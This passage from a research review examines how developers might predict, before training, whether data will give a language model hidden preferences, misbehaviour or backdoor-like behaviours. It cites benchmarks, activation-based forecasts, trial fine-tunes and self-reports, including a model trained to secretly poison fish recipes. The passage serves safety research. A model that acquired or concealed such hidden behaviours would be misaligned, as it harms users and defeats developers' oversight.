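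*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing an error rate. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a dataset will clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The main score is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

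Current models did badly when simply shown 100 training examples and asked for a probability, with scores from 0.48 to 0.65. The version closest to an in-context test, in which the model about to be trained forecasts its own behaviour, scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The models to be trained were weaker than the other forecasters, so this score may not mean that models are especially bad at predicting themselves.

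GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' study but no better than chance in Chen and colleagues' study, where it was right 48.8% of the time on a balanced set of cases. A difference in the tasks may explain this. Ye and colleagues told the model that the dataset caused one of eight behaviours and asked which. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given behaviour would appear at all, and in their test set it did so only about 22% of the time. A model may be able to tell which behaviour a dataset would encourage without knowing whether the effect would be large enough to matter. A developer checking for a dangerous fact faces the kind of question Chen and colleagues asked.

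Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by splitting up the problem. An AI agent searches the whole dataset and reports any bad patterns. Another model uses the report to rate how consistently the data encourage each misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines each rating with how often that misbehaviour had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model being fine-tuned already showed it. This system scored 0.801 on models stronger than any it had learned from, and was right on 69.7% of the balanced cases.

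Given the same numbers without the statistical model, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost as good a ranking (0.785) but much less accurate probabilities. Reading training data in a prompt can evidently provide useful information, but turning it into a reliable probability requires a record of how earlier training runs turned out, which nobody has for hidden facts.

### Forecasts from internal activity

Other researchers run the model on the training documents and examine its internal activity instead of asking it about the data. This requires access to the model's internals.

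*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets that seem harmless but give a model an odd preference, such as naming the panda as its favourite animal. Its method has three steps.

1. Run the untrained model on each training document separately and record its activity at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these records over the documents to get one vector h for each layer.
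3. Ask the untrained model the test questions while adding α × h to its activity, and count how often it gives the answer in question.

The number α sets the strength of the push. The table compares the forecasts for Qwen3-14B with how often the model named each favourite before and after fine-tuning.

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
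| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast got the direction right in three cases out of four, but it was often far off on the size. It missed most of the rise for Reagan, and for pandas on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted 23.2% when fine-tuning produced 63.4%. Even a rough indication of direction is an improvement, because neither a keyword search of the data nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected anything.

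The New York forecast got the direction of the change wrong. Fine-tuning on neutral data also reduced the rate at which Qwen3-14B named the city to 0.8%, so most of the drop probably had nothing to do with the hidden preference. A forecast based on what the documents contain will miss changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of content.

The choice of α is another weakness. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a test with eight of the Reagan documents, the forecast was 15.4% with α = 1, 21.0% with α = 2 and 2.4% with α = 3, because the model produces nonsense when α is too high. A developer would need a way to choose α without knowing the right answer. The method does take less computing time than fine-tuning. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on Qwen3-14B, against 2,519 for fine-tuning.

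With this method, as in training, the model processes each document separately and never has to compare them, which might help it find hidden values that a prompted model misses. A preference for pandas could leave a faint trace in every document, which averaging would strengthen. But it is less clear that averaging would recover "Paris" from thousands of distances, since each distance on its own fits many places. No one appears to have tried the method on Locations.

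A model's activity was also a better guide than written descriptions to how training it on one value, such as honesty, would affect its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values separately and measured the effect of each on 66 values. They then checked whether pairs of values that were more similar before training also influenced each other more. The correlation was 0.05 when similarity was based on written descriptions of the values, and 0.45 when it was based on the model's activity while applying them. The highest correlation any symmetric measure could achieve was about 0.89.

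*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result about models that misbehave widely after training on narrow bad examples. The models' activity on the test questions before that training could be used to predict how well-behaved their answers would be afterwards. So some of what determines the result of training can be measured in the model beforehand, even if the model can't report it when asked.

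### Do prompt and training results rise and fall together?

If a model uses the same ability to find a hidden value from a prompt and from training data, its performance on the two tasks should rise and fall together as training proceeds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* partly checks this by testing two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, at many checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of pretraining).

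Results on the prompt tests changed sharply between nearby points in pretraining. In one test, the answers to the sums in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the count. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The same models' results on standard tests stayed steady, so these swings weren't just noise in the scoring.

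Another test closely resembled the hidden-city task but put all the evidence in the prompt. The model read about 90 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure, such as the name of his dog, and had to work out that he was Adolf Hitler. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B gave the right name about 90% of the time. But on questions that required knowing who he was, such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who asked only for the name would have thought the model's ability was stable.

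The researchers also fine-tuned the checkpoints on versions of Functions and Locations, and those results fluctuated too. A model can apparently gain and lose the ability to learn a hidden value through fine-tuning as pretraining continues. The researchers don't report whether the prompt and fine-tuning results were correlated, so we can't tell whether they fluctuated together.

Results from prompt tests and fine-tuning may not match closely, since the prompt tests didn't even agree well with each other. With reversed labels, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on film reviews and on questions sorted by topic had a correlation near zero. It would be surprising if a prompt test predicted fine-tuning on a different task better than it predicted another prompt test of the same kind.

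One result, however, suggests that prompt tests can help predict something about what a model will gain from training. The researchers used their prompt tests to pick a strong checkpoint, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and a weak one, at 4.9 trillion. After further training on mathematics, the strong one scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the weak one 29.8%. After more general training, the strong one was also better at resisting attempts to start a harmful answer on its behalf (53% versus 21%). But this is mainly a comparison of two checkpoints picked because their prompt test results were far apart, and neither outcome involves a hidden variable.

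OLMo's developers have published its intermediate checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power could run the missing comparison. They would give each checkpoint the Locations documents in a prompt, fine-tune a copy on the same documents, and correlate the two sets of scores across checkpoints. A high correlation would support using in-context tests, at least to rank models. It wouldn't show that a model with a low prompt score is safe to train, because the fine-tuned copy could score higher than the prompted model at every checkpoint.

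### In-context tests as a cheap first screen

A defender of in-context tests could accept all of this and still use them, because they take little enough compute to run on thousands of sets of documents. The developer would treat a success as a reason to look closer, even though training might not have taught the model the same thing, and would treat a failure as very weak evidence of safety.

Used in this way, the test doesn't need to imitate training. The developer can give the documents to the strongest model available, let it reason at length and run code, and try several formats. The test is then about what the documents imply rather than what one particular model would learn from them. If a very capable model finds nothing, that is more reassuring than if GPT-3.5 finds nothing when answering immediately, though how much more is unknown.

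The harder problem is deciding what to put in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only documents relevant to the question, but a developer with billions of documents doesn't know which ones contain the hints, and irrelevant documents can make the results worse. Chlon and Huang found that irrelevant context had this effect on a network that reconstructs 3D shapes from scattered points. The network needed about 5 bits to encode a small feature of a chair. Adding eight patches of points that missed the feature raised this to about 9 bits, while one patch that included the feature cut it to almost zero. Language models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material, but a prompt could still fail because the developer picked the wrong documents.

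### Small trial fine-tunes

A more direct approach is to train a small model on the documents and test what it learns. This takes more compute than prompting but much less than training a large model. It relies on the assumption that large models learn what small ones do, but not on the assumption that learning from all the documents at once is like learning from them piece by piece.

Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that trial fine-tunes can catch effects that reading the data misses. They found all their datasets by training Qwen3 1.7B, and 72% of the datasets also produced the target behaviour in all five of the other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion weights. Among the datasets whose effect every AI reader had missed, 53% did so. But some effects disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again, so one trial may not be enough.

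These figures show how often an effect in a small model carries over to larger ones, but they also leave out what the developer most needs to know, which is how often a large model learns something that the small one missed. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 learned several hidden values better than GPT-3.5 did, so a developer could easily take false reassurance from a small model's failure. Chen and colleagues also gave their prompted forecasters the results of weaker models trained on the same data, but those forecasts were less accurate than the ones from their own system, which used no trial on that dataset.

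Trials may be more useful for predicting how far a known effect will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use neither prompts nor internal activity for their forecasts. They fine-tune a model on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, measure how often it gives unsafe answers on that subject, and predict how often it will do so on another, such as home repairs. Across five models of 7 to 14 billion weights and many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

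Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a is −0.8 and b is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should then give unsafe repair advice about 21% of the time, and one at 84% should reach about 42%. (These values of a and b are invented.)

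The line fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects, explaining at least 90% of the variation. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, and the line typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. Training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less, so a trial has to train the same layers as the real run. A developer could use such a line to estimate how a larger model will behave on new subjects, but only after training that model and measuring it on the original subject.

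*TuneAhead* (2026) uses short trial runs and dataset statistics to predict how well fine-tuning will work. The method is meant to save computing time, and the paper warns against using it as a safety filter.

### Questioning the trained model

The most direct test is to train the model and ask it. A developer worried about one dangerous fact knows what to ask about, and can use both reflection and downstream questions. The developer should also check the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, if they are available, because in the Coins task these contained information that was missing from the models' answers.

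Finding something that nobody thought to ask about is much harder. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested ways of getting a model to describe its own hidden behaviour when asked general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. They used seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. One added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only to those for fish.

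An earlier method makes a model report what it has learned by adding a small set of weights trained on other models with known hidden behaviours. Its success rate ranged from 100% for some behaviours to 0% for others. Where it failed, the model confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time, which could mislead a developer more than no report would. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the added weights separately for each model, using that model's own training data. Their version detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. The test was small, covering seven behaviours in one model. The method also requires the model's weights and training data, but a developer checking its own model has both.

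A developer who questions a model only after training can't save the cost of training it, but can still decide not to release it. During a long pretraining run, the developer could also question intermediate checkpoints and stop early if one of them has learned the fact. OLMo 3's results changed so much between neighbouring checkpoints that the developer would need to test several, and not rely on one that seemed not to have learned it.
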